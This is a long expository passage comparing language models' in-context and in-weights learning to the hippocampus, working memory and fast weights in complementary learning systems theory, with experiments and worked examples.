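| Mazes | Low, with some success from exploring | Clearly better, but far from perfect | Fails on the unpracticed objects |

The ordinary models had learned the material, since they could recite the codes and could encode the unpracticed symbols when the code was in their context. Neither training on more examples at once nor retrieving irrelevant documents helped them, so the benefit of retrieval came from the content retrieved.

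The last column of the table shows that retrieval alone is not enough. In the reversal task, one in eight training documents normally stated a fact together with its reverse, which let the model practice getting one from the other. Without these documents, the model mostly failed to use the right fact even when retrieval put it in the context. The researchers removed similar practice from the other two tasks. In one version of the mazes, this practice normally came from finding five objects in a row in the same maze, which rewarded the model for remembering what it had passed. The need for such practice agrees with Chan and colleagues' finding that learning from context depends on the training data.

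The view is consistent with models generalizing better from the context in these experiments, even though complementary learning systems theory assigns generalization to the slow store. The ability to reverse a fact is itself general knowledge, which the model learned from thousands of examples and holds in its weights, while the context supplies the particular fact. Models also generalized well from their weights in other ways, for example by encoding new messages with symbols they had practiced. They did badly when they had to apply one specific fact from the weights to a kind of question that training had never connected with it.

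If this is right, a fast store has a second function. In the 1995 theory, it protects old knowledge from interference. Lampinen and colleagues add that it keeps an experience in a form that the learner can later use for a purpose unforeseen at the time. Some evidence from animals supports this. Kimble and Greene found in 1968 that rats with hippocampal damage showed no latent learning. But Kimble and other colleagues reported in 1982 that such rats could show it, so the hippocampus is probably necessary only for some kinds of latent learning.

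Perfect retrieval also leaves out much of the difficulty of memory, which is finding the right experience among thousands. In one version of the mazes, the researchers had to select past runs that took place in the same maze, involved the same object and started at or near the model's current position. A real memory system would have to make that selection itself. The benefit was also small on a version of the invented-categories test where the training documents offered little practice in using context. Ordinary models did fairly well there when related facts revealed the answer.

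### External memory as the counterpart of the hippocampus

In the latent-learning experiments, past episodes are stored outside the context and enter it only when needed. This suggests a different version of the view, in which the hippocampus corresponds to external memory and the context is only where the model uses the retrieved episodes.

*A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2026) uses such a system to model how people decide what to do. A language model represents the neocortex, a bank of written memories represents the hippocampus, and the model's current text represents a workspace spread across the cortex. When something happens, the system finds the memory most similar to the current text and adds it to the workspace. The language model then continues the text to produce an action, and the system saves the whole episode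 as a new memory.

In their example, Alice sees an apple and a banana. If the system retrieves memories that she is hungry and likes apples, the model will probably have her eat the apple. If it also retrieves a memory that her friend Bob asked her to save the apple for him, she will probably eat the banana. A single request like Bob's belongs in the fast store. If a plate replaces the banana, though, the system doesn't need a memory that plates are inedible, because the weights, which are the slow store, already contain this common knowledge.

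Leibo and colleagues give both versions. Elsewhere, they call the design of language models "strikingly similar" to complementary learning systems, and compare learning from context to the hippocampus and the cortical workspace together. Li and Li (2024), in *Memory, Consciousness and Large Language Model*, argue that models don't need external memory because the context, which preserves the order of events, is already their memory for events. They say people add databases only because contexts are too short. Most models at the time could take in 4,000 to 16,000 tokens. Context windows have since reached a million tokens, which makes their argument stronger for a single long session.

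The context doesn't help once the session ends, however. The hippocampus has to hold an experience long enough for replay to strengthen it in the neocortex, which took weeks in Kim and Fanselow's rats. A context that disappears when the customer closes the chat can't do this, but a file can last for years. External memory is therefore closer to the hippocampus in how long it lasts, while the context is closer in how quickly and flexibly a model can use its contents. A file has no effect on a model's behavior until something copies it into the context.

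External memory is also an imperfect match for the brain's fast store. Gershman and colleagues propose that the medial temporal lobe holds the keys to our memories, while the neocortex holds the values. If so, recalling an event means using the fast store to find content in the slow one. A memory file, by contrast, contains its own content, and retraining the model doesn't change it. The closest thing to the brain's arrangement may be the version of the maze task in which the system saved the model's internal states instead of its observations. Lampinen and colleagues suspect that these memories became harder to use as training changed the weights used to read them.

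### Differences that the view's supporters accept

Supporters of the view accept that the match is inexact. One difference is that a transformer can keep a million tokens available without effort. Bhandarkar and McClelland point out that activity in the brain fades quickly unless something keeps it going, and that people can keep only four or five unrelated items active at once. They take this as a reason to compare the context with the hippocampus. A person following a long conversation must store most of it outside active memory, and they suggest that a structure like the hippocampus could hold both the earlier parts of the conversation and memories from long ago. It would probably store them in the connections between neurons, since the brain has 10,000 to 100,000 times as many connections as neurons. Such a store has a fixed capacity, so new memories gradually weaken old ones, whereas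 a transformer stores a passage from the start of the session as exactly as one from a minute ago.

The model also loses its context completely. Bhandarkar and McClelland's model starts each new sequence with a fresh set of fast connections, as an ordinary transformer starts with an empty cache. Li and Li compare a model with a short context to some patients with amnesia. HM, who could hardly form new memories of events, is an example.

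But HM kept his much older memories, which, according to the theory, his neocortex had already absorbed before the operation. A language model does not automatically transfer information from its context to its weights in this way. Leibo and colleagues compare consolidation to fine-tuning, a separate step that somebody has to carry out, and they leave open how best to do it. If the retailer's assistant has run for a year and nobody has saved its conversations or trained it on them, it has kept no more from its first month than from yesterday.

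## The view that the context is working memory

The context empties at the end of every session. In this respect it is more like working memory, which empties all the time, than like the hippocampus. People use working memory to keep a phone number in mind while they dial, or to follow a long sentence to its end. *Teaching Autoregressive Language Models Complex Tasks By Demonstration* (2021) quotes a definition in which working memory provides "temporary storage and manipulation" of information for tasks such as reasoning. Its capacity is small. Most people can hold seven random digits by repeating them, but fourteen are much harder. *Working Memory Capacity of ChatGPT* (2023) points out that the brain stores long-term memories in the connections between neurons, while working memory seems to depend on neurons staying active. There is a similar difference between a language model's weights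 and the temporary results it computes from its context.

In *Parallel trade-offs in human cognition and neural networks*, Russin, Pavlick and Frank (2025) liken in-context learning to working memory and the prefrontal cortex rather than to the hippocampus. The prefrontal cortex is a region behind the forehead that helps people keep a goal or rule in mind.

Whether we treat the context as working memory or as the fast memory system affects what we should expect from it. In McClelland and colleagues' formula, a stronger memory in the fast system makes the slow system learn more, because of replay. Working memory lets people manipulate material for the present task, for example by reversing a list of digits, but it keeps no record of past episodes. According to Russin and colleagues, it also makes the slow system learn less, because a task that working memory has solved leaves few errors to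 learn from. Both effects could occur in a brain, since much replay happens later, during sleep. A language model has no automatic replay, so it would show only the reduction in learning unless a developer added replay.

### Three principles and a worked example

Training examples can come in a blocked order, which keeps related examples together, or an interleaved order, which shuffles them. Russin and colleagues propose three principles:

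1. In-weights learning lasts when the context is gone. It works better with interleaved examples, because training on one block damages what the network learned from the block before. It is bad at applying known rules in new combinations.
2. In-context learning can apply rules in new combinations and can work better with blocked examples, but less of it lasts.
3. When the context is enough to solve a task, the network makes few errors, so training hardly changes its weights. When the context isn't enough, the errors are larger and the weights change more.

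The third principle holds because the size of a weight change in training depends on the error. Suppose a network should output 1, and its output is the sum of a fixed contribution from the context and a single weight that starts at 0. Each training step adds a tenth of the remaining error to the weight.

| Contribution of the context | First error | First weight change | Output after 10 steps, with the context | Output after 10 steps, without it |
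| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.97 | 0.07 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.83 | 0.33 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.65 | 0.65 |

The network with the most help from its context does best during training and worst once the context is gone.

Language models train on the probability of the next token, but the effect is similar. The upward push on the correct token's score is 1 minus the probability the model already gives it. If the refund line in the prompt raises the probability of "14" from 5% to 99%, the push falls from 0.95 to 0.01. A retailer that leaves the line in every training prompt may therefore end up with a model that hasn't learned the rule. (This is a simplification, because a real network's weights also determine how it reads the context, and training can change that too.)

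### Learning categories

To test the principles, Russin and colleagues adapted a 2016 experiment that Noh and colleagues ran on people. The items vary in two features, such as the length and angle of a line. Each feature has eight values, and the resulting 64 items are divided into two categories. In the rule-like version, one feature decides the category, so short lines might be A and long ones B. In the rotated version, the boundary is turned by 45 degrees, so the learner has to weigh both features and can't easily put the rule into words. The networks were given 16 items from each category, either one category after the other or all 32 shuffled, and were tested for generalization on the other 32.

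People did better with blocked items when the categories were rule-like (d = 0.47) and with shuffled items when they weren't (d = 0.33), where d is the difference between the average scores in standard deviations. Both effects are modest, and the scores under the two orders overlap a lot.

Because networks have to be trained before they can learn from context, Russin and colleagues first gave small transformers 12,000 other category tasks, all of them rule-like and blocked, so that they could solve a new task from its examples alone. Then they froze the weights and tested the networks on new tasks. For comparison, they trained other networks directly on a single task, without this preparation. An earlier version of the paper, *The Dynamic Interplay Between In-Context and In-Weight Learning* (2025), gives the accuracies:

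| Categories and order | Weights only, studied items | Context only, new items |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rule-like, blocked | 50% | 99.1% |
| Rule-like, interleaved | 100% | 88.9% |
| Rotated, blocked | 50% | 70.9% |
| Rotated, interleaved | 97.9% | 62.8% |

When the networks learned only through their weights, they needed shuffled items in both versions. If the items came in blocks, they forgot the first category while training on the second. When they learned only from context, they did better on rule-like tasks, and better still when the items in those tasks came in blocks.

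Finally, the researchers also let the prepared networks train on the new task. On blocked rule-like tasks, the networks already answered almost perfectly from context, so their weights barely changed and they forgot almost nothing. On rotated tasks, they often failed to answer correctly from context, and the errors changed their weights. Accuracy on the studied items was 61.8% when the items were blocked and 100% when they were shuffled. A single network could therefore show both human effects.

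However, the blocking advantage appears on new items before any training on the task, while the interleaving advantage appears on studied items after training. On shuffled rule-like tasks, the networks recovered quickly once training began, so their blocking advantage may matter only at the start.

### Combining rules

The second experiment comes from a 2022 study of people by Dekker and colleagues. Each of 25 colored animals has a place on a grid. Its color determines one coordinate and the kind of animal determines the other. Learners see nine animals, which make up one row and one column, and must work out where the other 16 belong. If blue means column 3 and alligators are in row 2, a learner can place a blue alligator without having seen one. Of the 58 people who studied the row and the column in separate blocks, 47 could generalize like this, compared with 36 of the 60 who studied them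 shuffled.

Networks that learned only in their weights mastered the nine examples when they were shuffled, but did poorly on new combinations. Prepared networks with frozen weights placed every new combination correctly when the examples came in blocks, but only 23% when they were shuffled. This gap is far bigger than in people.

The networks showed this blocking advantage because they had again been prepared only on blocked, rule-like tasks. Networks prepared on shuffled examples did well with either order. Networks prepared on rotated grids showed the advantage on rotated grids instead. So the second principle describes a property that in-context learning may or may not acquire, depending on its training data.

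The tests on existing language models are more informative here, because nobody had prepared them for the task. With the nine examples in its context, Llama 2 placed 93.9% of the new combinations correctly when the examples came in blocks and 83.0% when they were shuffled. GPT-3.5 got 77 out of 80 with blocks and 63 out of 80 with shuffled examples, though this difference was not statistically significant on its own. On the rotated grid, Llama 2 got about 24% and GPT-3.5 about 1%. Russin and colleagues suspect that models learn to benefit from blocks because people usually write about related things together. Both models are from 2023, and newer ones may depend less on the order of the examples.

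For a network, order can mean the order of examples in its context or the order of its training steps. In people, the two normally coincide. When Russin and colleagues separated them on the rule-like grid, blocking the examples in the context and shuffling the training steps led to good generalization and no forgetting. Shuffling the context and blocking the training steps led to poor generalization and a lot of forgetting. A company that fine-tunes a model can set the two orders independently, so it doesn't have to choose between blocking and shuffling as a human teacher does.

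### Flexibility and retention

If success in context reduces weight change, then making the context harder to use should help the network retain more. Russin and colleagues tested this by randomly blocking attention to examples in the context during training. The more they blocked, the worse the networks generalized from context and the longer they took to learn the studied items. But the networks also made more errors, so their weights changed more, and they retained more when tested without any examples in the context. Adding noise to the values that attention retrieves had the same effect.

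People show a similar trade-off. In one common task, they learn by trial and error which of three responses goes with each of two to six images. They learn almost immediately when there are few images, because they can rely on working memory. When there are many, they learn more slowly and their brains show stronger signs of prediction errors, but they remember the responses better later. In *The neurocognitive role of working memory load* (2023), 56 people did a different learning task in a brain scanner. Adding a memory task slowed their learning and increased error signals in the striatum, a region deep in the brain important for learning from rewards.

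Collins (2025), who had produced some of the earlier evidence with Frank, challenges this explanation in *A habit and working memory model as an alternative account*. If the slow process learns from errors, people should become less likely to repeat a response that has already failed. Collins reanalyzed seven datasets from 594 people and found that this tendency largely disappeared when they had to learn six images at once. The best model combined working memory with a habit process that strengthens whatever response a person makes, right or wrong. The third principle would still hold for neural networks, because their training uses errors by design. But the human trade-off would need another explanation, and it would no longer be good evidence that brains and networks work alike.

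### Exact recall and the missing capacity limit

Simple memory tests show the difference in capacity between people and transformers. In *Simulating Human Memory with Language Models*, Wang, Tomlin and colleagues (2026) gave ten memory tests to 50 people and nine models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. People could repeat 6.88 digits on average, while every model repeated 20, and the models were close to perfect on all ten tests. Telling the models to imitate people with limited memories usually made little difference. Their scores became more human when they could write at most four notes and had to answer from the notes alone. The models therefore resembled human working memory more closely without access to most of their context, which is evidence against treating context and working memory as the same thing.

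Supporters can answer that the comparison is about what a context does, not how much it holds. Traylor, Merullo and colleagues (2024) make this case in *Transformer Mechanisms Mimic Frontostriatal Gating Operations*. In their models of the brain, circuits that link the prefrontal cortex to deeper regions act as gates that control what enters working memory, where it goes and what a person uses from it. They trained a tiny transformer to track two slots, with an instruction to store or ignore each new symbol. It learned to give 86.8% of the attention in its second layer to symbols it had to store and 0.4% to those it had to ignore. When they changed "store" to "ignore" in the keys for a symbol, attention moved away from it every time. This is a real similarity in function, but the ignored symbols stay in the cache, so the transformer's gate controls access rather than storage.

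Another answer is that models do have a limit, but on how well they use items rather than how many they can hold. *Language Models Share a Readout Bottleneck in Working Memory* (Gong, 2026) tested 15 models on the N-back task, which asks whether each letter matches the one N positions earlier. Median sensitivity, which is 0 at chance, fell from 2.57 at N = 1 to 0.52 at N = 6. At N = 2, the models wrongly accepted 79% of letters that matched a letter one position away from the correct one, compared with 4% of other wrong letters. People make the same kind of mistake. When the models missed a true match, their attention had usually found the right letter. Making attention more selective hardly helped, but partly erasing the identity of the other letters improved performance in 42 of 43 cases. This suggests that other letters interfere with the decision after the model has found the right one.

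Old information can interfere in much longer texts too. In *Unable to Forget*, Wang and Sun (2025) gave models a stream of changing values for 46 variables and asked for the last value of each. Accuracy fell roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the number of updates. The decline also appeared when the researchers kept the text length constant, and telling the models to ignore old values helped only a little. In people, the interference levels off, apparently because they can detach outdated values from working memory. The amount of interference also depends on training. In *When Context Sticks* (2026), models saw examples of a linear function followed by examples of a quadratic one. More linear examples generally increased their errors after the switch, and a random training order made them much more susceptible to this interference.

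These limits don't show that the context is working memory rather than a fast store like the hippocampus, because similar memories can interfere in the hippocampus too. The limits also depend on the test. Wang, Tomlin and colleagues found nearly perfect N-back performance up to N = 3, even in small models. Their results may differ from Gong's partly because Gong put four misleading letters in every sequence and measured the models' immediate preference between two answers.

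### Memory for single events

People can remember yesterday's lunch, although they ate it only once and haven't kept it in working memory since. Neither kind of learning in Russin and colleagues' networks does this, so on this view something else, such as external memory, has to correspond to the hippocampus.

Russin and colleagues also don't think two kinds of learning require two separate systems. In their experiments, the same network does both using the same weights. They suggest this could explain why brain scans show so much overlap between the regions people use for rule-like and rotated categories. The prefrontal cortex may still specialize in learning from the current context, because it is good at keeping information active until something replaces it.

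## The view that context and weights are one system

Russin and colleagues' networks use a single set of weights to learn both from context and from training. Other researchers go further and doubt that context and weights are separate stores. They can rewrite the effect of a context as a change to the weights. Some models also keep their context in a matrix that works like a layer of weights, and a formula from probability theory adds the influences of context and weights on one scale. If the two are one system, complementary learning systems theory assumes a division that language models don't have.

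### Rewriting a context as a weight change

In each layer of a transformer, attention gathers information from earlier tokens and passes a list of numbers to a block of ordinary weights. Call this list a when the context is missing and a′ when it is present. The block first multiplies the list by a weight matrix W, so it works with Wa in one case and Wa′ in the other. Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*, asked whether a change to W could make up for the missing context. Such a change, M, has to satisfy

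(W + M)a = Wa′

which means that Ma must equal W(a′ − a). The smallest change that does this is

M = W(a′ − a)aᵀ / |a|²

Here aᵀ is a written as a row, and |a|² is the sum of its squared entries. Multiplying M by a produces aᵀa, which equals |a|² and cancels the denominator, leaving W(a′ − a), as required. The rest of the network then receives the same numbers as before and gives the same output.

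Suppose W is (2, 3) and a question about refunds gives a = (1, 0) without the retailer's prompt and a′ = (1, 1) with it. Multiplying by W gives 2 without the prompt and 5 with it. The formula gives M = (3, 0), so the weights become (5, 3), and multiplying a by these new weights also gives 5.

This simple version leaves out the skip connections around attention. When they are included, the biases in each layer must also change. Dherin and colleagues calculated all the changes for a ten-layer transformer. With those changes and no context, its results differed by about a millionth from those of the original model with the context.

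However, M depends on a, which differs from one query to the next. Suppose a second question gives a = (0, 1), and the prompt should raise its result by 1. The change (3, 0) would add 0 to this result, while (3, 1) would work for both questions. For a third question, with a = (1, 1), (3, 1) would raise the result by 4. If the prompt should raise that one by only 1, no single change to W can work for all three. A real session involves thousands of tokens, each with its own change in every layer, and these changes don't combine into one stored memory of the prompt. Dherin and colleagues call the changes implicit because the computer never calculates them in normal use.

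A single change can still come close. In a one-layer model, the researchers fitted one change to as many as 100 queries at once. The more queries they used, the better the change worked on new ones. *PatchKV* (2026) describes a similar method for long contexts. It fits a change to a set of reference queries and merges it into the model to make up for a compressed cache.

The exact result is limited as evidence about learning because it holds for any weights, including the random ones a network has before training. Even a network that can't learn from its context undergoes these implicit changes. Better evidence comes from a transformer that had learned to fit linear functions from examples in its context. As it read more examples, the implicit changes pointed in much the same direction as the changes from training on those examples, and both reduced the error at a similar rate. In a simplified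 model with specially chosen weights, reading the examples has exactly the same effect as one step of training on them. Both findings involve linear functions, and it is unclear how far the match extends to ordinary language.

### Models that keep their context in fast weights

The idea of storing temporary information in weights is older than the transformer. In *Using Fast Weights to Deblur Old Memories*, Hinton and Plaut (1987) gave every connection in a network two weights and used their sum. The slow weight held long-term knowledge, while the fast weight changed quickly and decayed toward zero.

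They trained this network on 100 random associations and then on 5 new ones, which damaged the old ones. When they retrained it on just 10 of the original 100, the other 90 at first improved almost as much. Each association was spread over many connections, so retraining on a few pushed all the weights back toward their earlier values. The fast weights temporarily canceled the damage, and once they decayed, the new associations would return. This kind of fast store differs from the hippocampus as the theory describes it because it holds a correction to the slow store, in the same connections, and keeps no separate record of each experience.

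Most later networks had only slow weights and the momentary activity of their units. Ba, Hinton and colleagues (2016), in *Using Fast Weights to Attend to the Recent Past*, saw "no good reason for this restriction", since connections in the brain change at many speeds. In the early 1990s, Schmidhuber had already built systems in which a slow network learned to write the weights of a fast one. Schlag, Irie and Schmidhuber (2021), in *Linear Transformers Are Secretly Fast Weight Programmers*, showed that a simplified form of attention does the same thing. Without the softmax step, a model doesn't need to keep every key and value. It can add each pair to a single matrix S as it reads:

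Sₜ = Sₜ₋₁ + vₜkₜᵀ

To recall something, the model multiplies S by the query. S therefore works like a weight matrix, except that it is built from the context and starts empty in each session. Its size stays the same however long the text gets. This kind of attention is called linear attention, and at least one recent model, Qwen3.5-0.8B, uses it in 18 of its 24 layers.

Storing everything in one matrix causes interference. Suppose the model stores the value 3 under the key (1, 0) and the value 5 under the key (0.6, 0.8). Then the matrix is S = 3 × (1, 0) + 5 × (0.6, 0.8) = (6, 4). Querying with the first key gives 6 instead of 3, and querying with the second gives 6 × 0.6 + 4 × 0.8 = 6.8 instead of 5. Each answer includes 0.6 times the other value because the dot product of the two keys is 0.6.

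Schlag and colleagues reduced the problem with a different rule. Before storing a value, the model computes what the key already returns and writes only the difference between that and the new value. After the first pair is stored, the second key returns 1.8, which is 3.2 less than its new value, so the model adds 3.2 × (0.6, 0.8) and S becomes (4.92, 2.56).

| Rule | Recall with the first key (should be 3) | Recall with the second key (should be 5) |
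| --- | --- | --- |
| Add every value in full | 6 | 6.8 |
| Write only the difference | 4.92 | 5 |

The newest item is now correct, but the older one is still wrong. At full strength, this rule is the one that damaged old facts in the network with two weights, where it represented learning in the slow store. So this kind of context is subject to the same interference as the weights. Keys at right angles to each other don't interfere, but if keys are 100 numbers long, at most 100 of them can all be at right angles to each other.

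An ordinary transformer keeps items apart by giving every token its own place in the cache, while linear attention mixes them together as it processes them. The comparison with the hippocampus therefore fits ordinary transformers better than models with linear attention, which is a problem for the view that any context is a fast store.

Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues (2025) take the argument furthest in *Nested Learning*. They describe a transformer as having two extreme update speeds. Attention adapts to every token, while the ordinary weights never change after training. On this account, pretraining is also a form of in-context learning, with all the training data as its context. They propose adding blocks of weights that update at intermediate speeds. The faster blocks would adapt and forget quickly, and the slower ones would hold knowledge for longer. If a fast block lost something,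 the model might partly recover it from a slower one. They built a model called Hope on this plan and got promising results on tasks such as learning new languages one after another.

Even so, they accept that current transformers move nothing from the context into the long-term weights, so their argument is mostly about how to build future models. A model with many speeds would also keep much of the original theory and only replace its two stores with a range of them.

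### Prior odds and evidence

Another argument for one system comes from Bayesian statistics, which describes how evidence should change a belief. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, treat a model's behavior as if it reflected a degree of belief. The weights supply the odds of a behavior before the model reads anything, and the context supplies evidence:

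log odds after the context = log odds before it + γN¹⁻ᵅ

N is the number of examples in the context. The constant γ sets how much they count, and α makes each example add less than the one before.

Suppose the retailer's model favors 30 days over 14 by 99 to 1, and its prompt contains N past conversations in which the assistant said 14 days. For simplicity, let γ be 1 and α be 0.5, so the evidence is the square root of N. The natural log odds of the 14-day answer start at −4.6.

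| Past conversations | Evidence | Log odds of 14 days | Probability of 14 days |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | −4.6 | 1% |
| 4 | 2 | −2.6 | 7% |
| 16 | 4 | −0.6 | 36% |
| 36 | 6 | 1.4 | 80% |
| 64 | 8 | 3.4 | 97% |

The 14-day answer becomes more likely than the old one after about 21 conversations. If the company had first trained the model until it gave that answer 10% of the time, about 5 would be enough. Training and context can replace each other here, because both simply add to the same total. (A direct instruction could count for far more than one example, and the formula doesn't cover it.)

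Bigelow and colleagues tested the formula mainly on Llama-3.1-8B. They showed the model up to 128 answers that fit a persona, such as a psychopath or a moral nihilist, then asked whether it would say certain statements. The formula's predictions had a correlation of 0.98 with the model's probabilities on data not used for fitting. They also tried activation steering, which adds a fixed list of numbers to the model's internal state as it runs. Within a moderate range, steering shifted the log odds in proportion to its strength, regardless of the number of examples, just as a change in the prior odds would.

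But the experiments never changed the weights. They used steering in place of a different prior, so they don't show that more training would only shift the starting odds. Chan and colleagues' results suggest that training might also change γ, which is how much the model learns from each example. The formula also covers only choices between two behaviors, and it fits average behavior better than single answers.

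Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, extend the Bayesian approach to training itself. In one experiment, they trained small transformers on sequences of balls drawn from a fixed set of urns. A model can predict the next ball by working out which of the familiar urns it is probably seeing, or by counting the balls drawn so far, which also works for a new urn. The researchers predicted the model's output as a weighted average of the two strategies:

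prediction = p × prediction from familiar urns + (1 − p) × prediction from counting

Training determines p, which rises when relying on familiar urns fits the training data better and falls when that strategy is much more complicated than counting. With three fitted constants, the formula matched the transformers very closely here and in two other tasks. On this account, training provides evidence about which strategy to use, the context provides evidence about the current sequence, and the same mathematics applies to both. Nobody knows yet whether the account holds for large language models, which may have many more than two strategies.

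Weights and context can play different roles in the same calculation. D'Angelo and Flammarion (2026), in *Transformers Learn Latent Mixture Models In-Context via Mirror Descent*, trained small transformers on sequences in which each token depended on one of several earlier tokens. A table of which token tends to follow which stayed the same in every sequence, but the importance of each earlier position varied. The transformers learned the table in their weights and estimated the importance of each position from the context. Using both, they made predictions close to the Bayesian optimum. This split between what all the sequences share and what is particular to one matches how the theory divides the work between its two stores.

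### Writing in-context learning into the weights

If a context amounts to a weight change, it should be possible to write that change into a model directly. In late 2026, Takehi and colleagues at MIT showed that large language models can edit the weights of other networks without training them, which they called weight-space programming. According to *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* (2026), GPT-6 Astra wrote all 20,486 weights of a network that plays a version of the game Breakout, in a single reply and without running any code. The network scored 517, compared with 25 for one with the same design after 500 million steps of reinforcement learning. (Despite the name, *Weight-Space Programming Doesn't Need Transformers* (2026) distinguishes this from Schmidhuber's systems, because here one model edits a separate one.)

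In *Weight-Space Programming Writes In-Context Learning and Matches Fine-Tuning in Language Models*, Skianis and Likas (2026) used the method to write the effect of a prompt into the weights of Qwen2.5-0.5B, a model with 494 million weights. They used six simple tasks, such as giving the opposite of a word, naming a country's capital or adding 7 to a number. The model got 89.3% right on average with 16 examples in its context and almost nothing right without them. They gave the same 16 examples to four stronger models, which had to edit the smaller one so that it could do the task without examples. The stronger models could inspect and run it but not train it.

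It worked about as well as the prompt. Edits by Claude Fable 5.1 reached 88.5%, and those by GPT-6 Astra reached 92.6%. These averages leave out unfinished attempts. The editing models also knew the tasks and often wrote extra examples. When the models could use only the 16 examples they were given, Astra's edits fell to 81.0%.

Most editing models found the same method without any hint. They measured how the examples shifted the smaller model's internal state, then changed its weights to produce that shift. In the smallest edits, they rewrote a few units that switched on when a prompt had the right format. Fable's typical edit changed 8,512 weights, or 0.002% of the model. *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* (2026) warns that a successful edit may come from trial and error rather than from understanding the weights. That concern matters less here because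 Skianis and Likas also examined the edits. In 37 of the 47 they took apart, the part they could interpret kept at least 90% of the accuracy.

The results changed when Skianis and Likas worded the prompt as a question and answer, a format that the editing models had not seen.

| Method | Accuracy with the original wording | Accuracy with the new wording |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 16 examples in the context | 89% | 89% |
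| Edit by Claude Fable 5.1 | 89% | 13% |
| Training a small change on the 16 examples | 88% | 48% |

The edited units mostly detected the prompt's format and responded almost as strongly to other tasks in that format. When GPT-6 Astra was told that four wordings would count, its edits averaged 78% across them but only about 21% on five other wordings. On those five, ordinary fine-tuning reached at most 30%, while examples in the context reached 80%. A fixed version of Dherin and colleagues' change reached only 13% even with the original wording, but Skianis and Likas tuned it only lightly, and a better version may exist.

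Edits for two different tasks also rarely worked together in one model, but an edit that covered both tasks from the start did as well as training on both. This resembles the benefit of mixed training in the penguin simulation.

### Persistence and generalization

Supporters of the two-store view can accept all the mathematics above. An implicit weight change gives the same output as the context for one query, but unlike a trained-in rule, it disappears with the context. Two weight changes can also produce the same answer to one question but different answers to the next, as happened with the edited models when the wording changed. The reversal curse is an even larger difference of this kind.

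A defender of the one-system view can reasonably reply that, for any reversed question a model answers correctly from its context, some change to the weights would produce the same answer, and ordinary training just failed to find it. The weights could then hold everything the context does, and the two would differ only in how they are changed. This is probably true for small sets of questions. But complementary learning systems theory is mainly about how memories change and how long they last. It treats the hippocampus and the neocortex as two systems even though both store memories in connections between neurons.

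The amount of data can also determine which way of learning works better, even when both are measured on the same scale. Chlon and Huang used their measure of bits saved to compare a model that learns from its context with one trained on the same data. Both predicted the air pressure around airfoils, the shapes of aircraft wings. With 128 designs to learn from, the test favored the trained model in every run. With 32, it favored the in-context model in two out of three runs.

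## Whether the two kinds of learning compete during training

To test whether context and weights are two stores or one system, researchers have trained small transformers on tasks that can be solved using either the context or memorized facts, then examined which parts of the model each solution depends on. Disabling the parts that serve one store should leave the other working if the two are separate, but they should share parts if they are one system.

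### Training data that favor context or weights

In the character-labeling task of Chan and colleagues, a model can label a character in two ways. It can find the same character earlier in the sequence and copy its label, or it can memorize the labels, because they stay the same throughout training. The researchers call a sequence bursty if the character to identify also appears several times earlier in it. Ordinary text is bursty too, since an article that mentions a rare surname once will probably mention it again. In-context learning needed bursty sequences and a large number of rare characters, and both made the models memorize less.

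Making the task harder also helped in-context learning. When each character appeared in 20 people's handwriting instead of as a single image, the models used the context more, apparently because the variation interfered with memorizing more than with copying.

In these experiments, whatever helped one kind of learning hurt the other, except when some characters were much more common than others. In one such dataset, the second most common character appeared half as often as the first, the third a third as often, and so on, which roughly matches word frequencies in many languages. Models trained on this data memorized the ten most common characters and still used the context for new ones, but they never memorized the rare ones. This looks like the division of labor in complementary learning systems theory, but it depended on the data, and in-context learning declined when the skew was steeper.

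### In-context learning that fades

Chan and colleagues stopped training after 500,000 steps. In *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers* (2023), Singh, Chan and colleagues trained the same kind of 12-layer model for up to 50 million steps. Every training sequence was bursty, so the context always contained the answer. The models learned to copy labels from the context and then slowly lost this ability, while their predictions on the training task kept improving.

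This may still fit Russin and colleagues' third principle, that weights change little when the context is enough to solve a task. The context was always enough here, but small changes can add up over millions of steps. Some attention goes to irrelevant examples, so a copied answer is never quite certain, and training can still reduce the small remaining error. Singh and colleagues proposed this explanation but did not test it.

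More characters and a moderate skew in their frequencies each slowed the fading. Widening the model, which gives every token a longer list of numbers shared by all layers, also slowed it, but adding layers had no consistent effect. When the researchers trained models on data that allowed only one solution, extra width consistently helped memorizing but not copying. The slower fading in wider models therefore probably came from less competition for space.

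They also stopped the fading, at least for the length of training, by adding a penalty on large weights. The models then memorized little or nothing. The penalty helped when it applied to the layers that process images or to the feed-forward layers between attention layers, where earlier studies had located memorized facts, but not when it applied only to the attention layers. This is some evidence that the two kinds of learning rely on separate parts of the model, although those parts clearly affect each other.

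### A hybrid of context and weights

In *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025) studied what replaces in-context learning, using a much simpler, attention-only transformer with two layers. They trained it on 12,800 characters. Each sequence had two labeled characters and a third to identify, which always matched one of the first two.

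Suppose that in training, character A always has the label 24 and character B the label 25. In each of four tests, the model has to give the label of A.

| Test | Labeled characters in the context | What the answer shows |
| --- | --- | --- |
| In-context | A with 0, B with 1 | Answering 0 requires the pairing in the context |
| In-weights | Two other characters with their usual labels | Answering 24 requires the weights alone |
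| Label only | Two other characters, one of them with 24 | Answering 24 requires the pairing in the weights, but the label is in view |
| Flipped | A with 25, B with 24 | 25 follows the context, 24 follows the weights |

In-context learning came first, and for a while the model mostly answered 25 on the flipped test. Between about 3 million and 20 million training sequences, it could also pass the label-only test, and its answers on the flipped test shifted toward 24. By the end, it answered 24 on the flipped test almost every time and scored 98.7% on the label-only test, where guessing between the two labels in view would give 50%.

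However, the model almost completely failed the in-weights test. Even after 16 times as much training, it gave the right label only 0.08% of the time, compared with 0.008% for guessing among all 12,800 labels. It used its weights to determine which label went with each input, but took the label itself from the context. So in-context learning can fade without the weights taking over the whole task. This isn't consolidation either, because the weights can't produce the answer alone.

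### How the two strategies share parts

In-context learning on this task relies on an induction head. A head is one of several attention units that work side by side in a layer, and an induction head finds an earlier match for the current token and copies what came after it. This takes two layers:

1. In the first layer, each label attends to the character before it, so the model's record of the label now includes information about that character.
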